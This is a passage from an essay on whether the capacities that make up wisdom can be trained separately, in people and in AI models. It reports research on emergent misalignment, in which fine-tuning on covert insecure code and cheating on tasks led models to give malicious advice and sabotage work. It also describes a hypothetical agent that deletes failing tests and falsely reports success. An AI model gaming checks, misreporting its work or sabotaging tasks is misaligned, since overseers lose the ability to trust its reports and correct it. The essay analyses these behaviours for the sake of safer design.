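Kallio and Tynjälä similarly say that we can separate the dimensions of wisdom in analysis but they are "inseparable" in wise action. This is true in the sense that a wise act uses several abilities at once, but abilities that are used together can sometimes be practised separately. Tennis players, for example, practise the toss on its own, even though a good serve combines it with other skills.

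Different people can also supply different parts, as long as the decision draws on all of them. Glück and Weststrate note that democratic institutions and a free press can prevent one person's unwise decisions, and that groups can be wiser than their members if they contain and use different kinds of knowledge. For example, a hot-tempered expert with a calm and tactful deputy may run a village well.

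### Strengthening the wrong person

The most practical worry is that training one capacity alone could do harm. Côté's studies found that knowing how to manage emotions strengthened the effects of selfish traits as well as kind ones. If a school taught all its pupils, including bullies, to read and manage emotions, the average pupil might behave no better and the worst might become more dangerous.

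This objection works only if emotional skill *can* grow without good character, so it can't be combined with the claim that the parts of wisdom are inseparable. It concerns what schools should teach, and the obvious reply is that they should also teach concern for others. In ReSource, learning to take other people's perspectives made participants more compassionate, which is slightly reassuring. But they had signed up for months of meditation, and a course that makes such people kinder might only make a con man better at deceiving people. Researchers could test this by offering perspective training to people who score high on Machiavellianism and observing how they treat others afterwards.

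Improving practical wisdom alone is less risky than it first seems. Better judgement would make the adviser to the criminal family more useful to his employers, but he might also use it to persuade them to call off a shooting. Ethical insight is the safest of the three to strengthen alone, though a cruel person could use it to find out what would hurt someone most.

### What happens when developers train AI models narrowly

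AI developers can copy a model, train the copy on one narrow task, and compare it with the original on everything else, which nobody can do with people. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. They trained it on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with code that contains security holes, without telling the user. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice on unrelated matters and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humanity. On eight chosen questions it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave almost none. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

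In another version, users asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same kind of code, but its other answers stayed normal, so learning to write bad code didn't cause the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from the deception, roughly that it was the sort of assistant that harms people.

Later studies found the same effect with harmful medical, financial and sporting advice, and in much smaller models. OpenAI researchers found patterns of activity inside a model that corresponded to a malicious character, and showed that training on a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage. In research by Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks became more likely to sabotage work in general. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting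 prevented most of the spread to other behavior, although it went on cheating.

These results are strong evidence that a model's behaviour in one area is connected with its behaviour in others, which gives some support to the unity of the virtues, or at least of the vices. But they concern what models tend to do, which is closer to having bad ends than to lacking ethical insight. A model that gives malicious advice may still be able to recognize that the advice is malicious. The models in these studies were also trained on human writing, in which people who harm others in one way often harm them in several. A model may have learned that pattern even if the capacities aren't connected in any deeper way.

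Researchers have also managed to train models to give bad advice in only one field, by penalizing any change in their answers elsewhere. This narrow habit was harder to learn and less stable than the general one. Spillover therefore seems to be the default, but developers can often prevent it if they look for it. Those who want to improve one capacity in a model should test the others too, because the training can change them unintentionally.

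### Building wisdom as a separate part

Chang proposes a more radical approach, a "wisdom layer" that sits above the part of an AI system that pursues goals. In his example, a coding agent told to clean up a collection of program files deletes the tests that reveal errors, removes other inconvenient files and reports success. Before any such action, the wisdom layer would have to record how far ahead it had considered the consequences, whom they would affect, and which losses would be permanent.

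The layer has four components. The first adjusts the goal to account for these three matters. The second checks whether the action is morally permissible under rules people have set. The third settles conflicts and passes hard cases to people. The fourth lets people revise the system's values but protects some of them from change under pressure. Chang writes that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced", because getting better at pursuing a goal gives a system no reason to check whether the goal is good.

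This is sensible engineering. A bank requires a second signature on large payments even when the first clerk is very clever. But Chang offers cases and arguments for the design and leaves testing to later work, so the design isn't yet evidence that wisdom and intelligence can be separated in practice. The layer also needs intelligence, because it has to understand what tests are for to recognize that deleting them is a serious loss. If the same model runs both parts, a fault such as emergent misalignment could affect both. A weaker model running the layer may not understand what the stronger one is doing.

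Developers could test Chang's separation by placing the same wisdom layer above a weak model and a strong one, then placing a weak layer and a strong one above the same model. If harmful actions became rarer only when the layer improved, the separation would look sound. If a good layer failed whenever the model below it was much more capable, the two would not operate independently, even though the design separates them. Even a layer that passed would cover only judgement and some of ethics. Nothing in the design makes it tactful when it has to tell the manager that her staffing plan leaves the residents unwashed.
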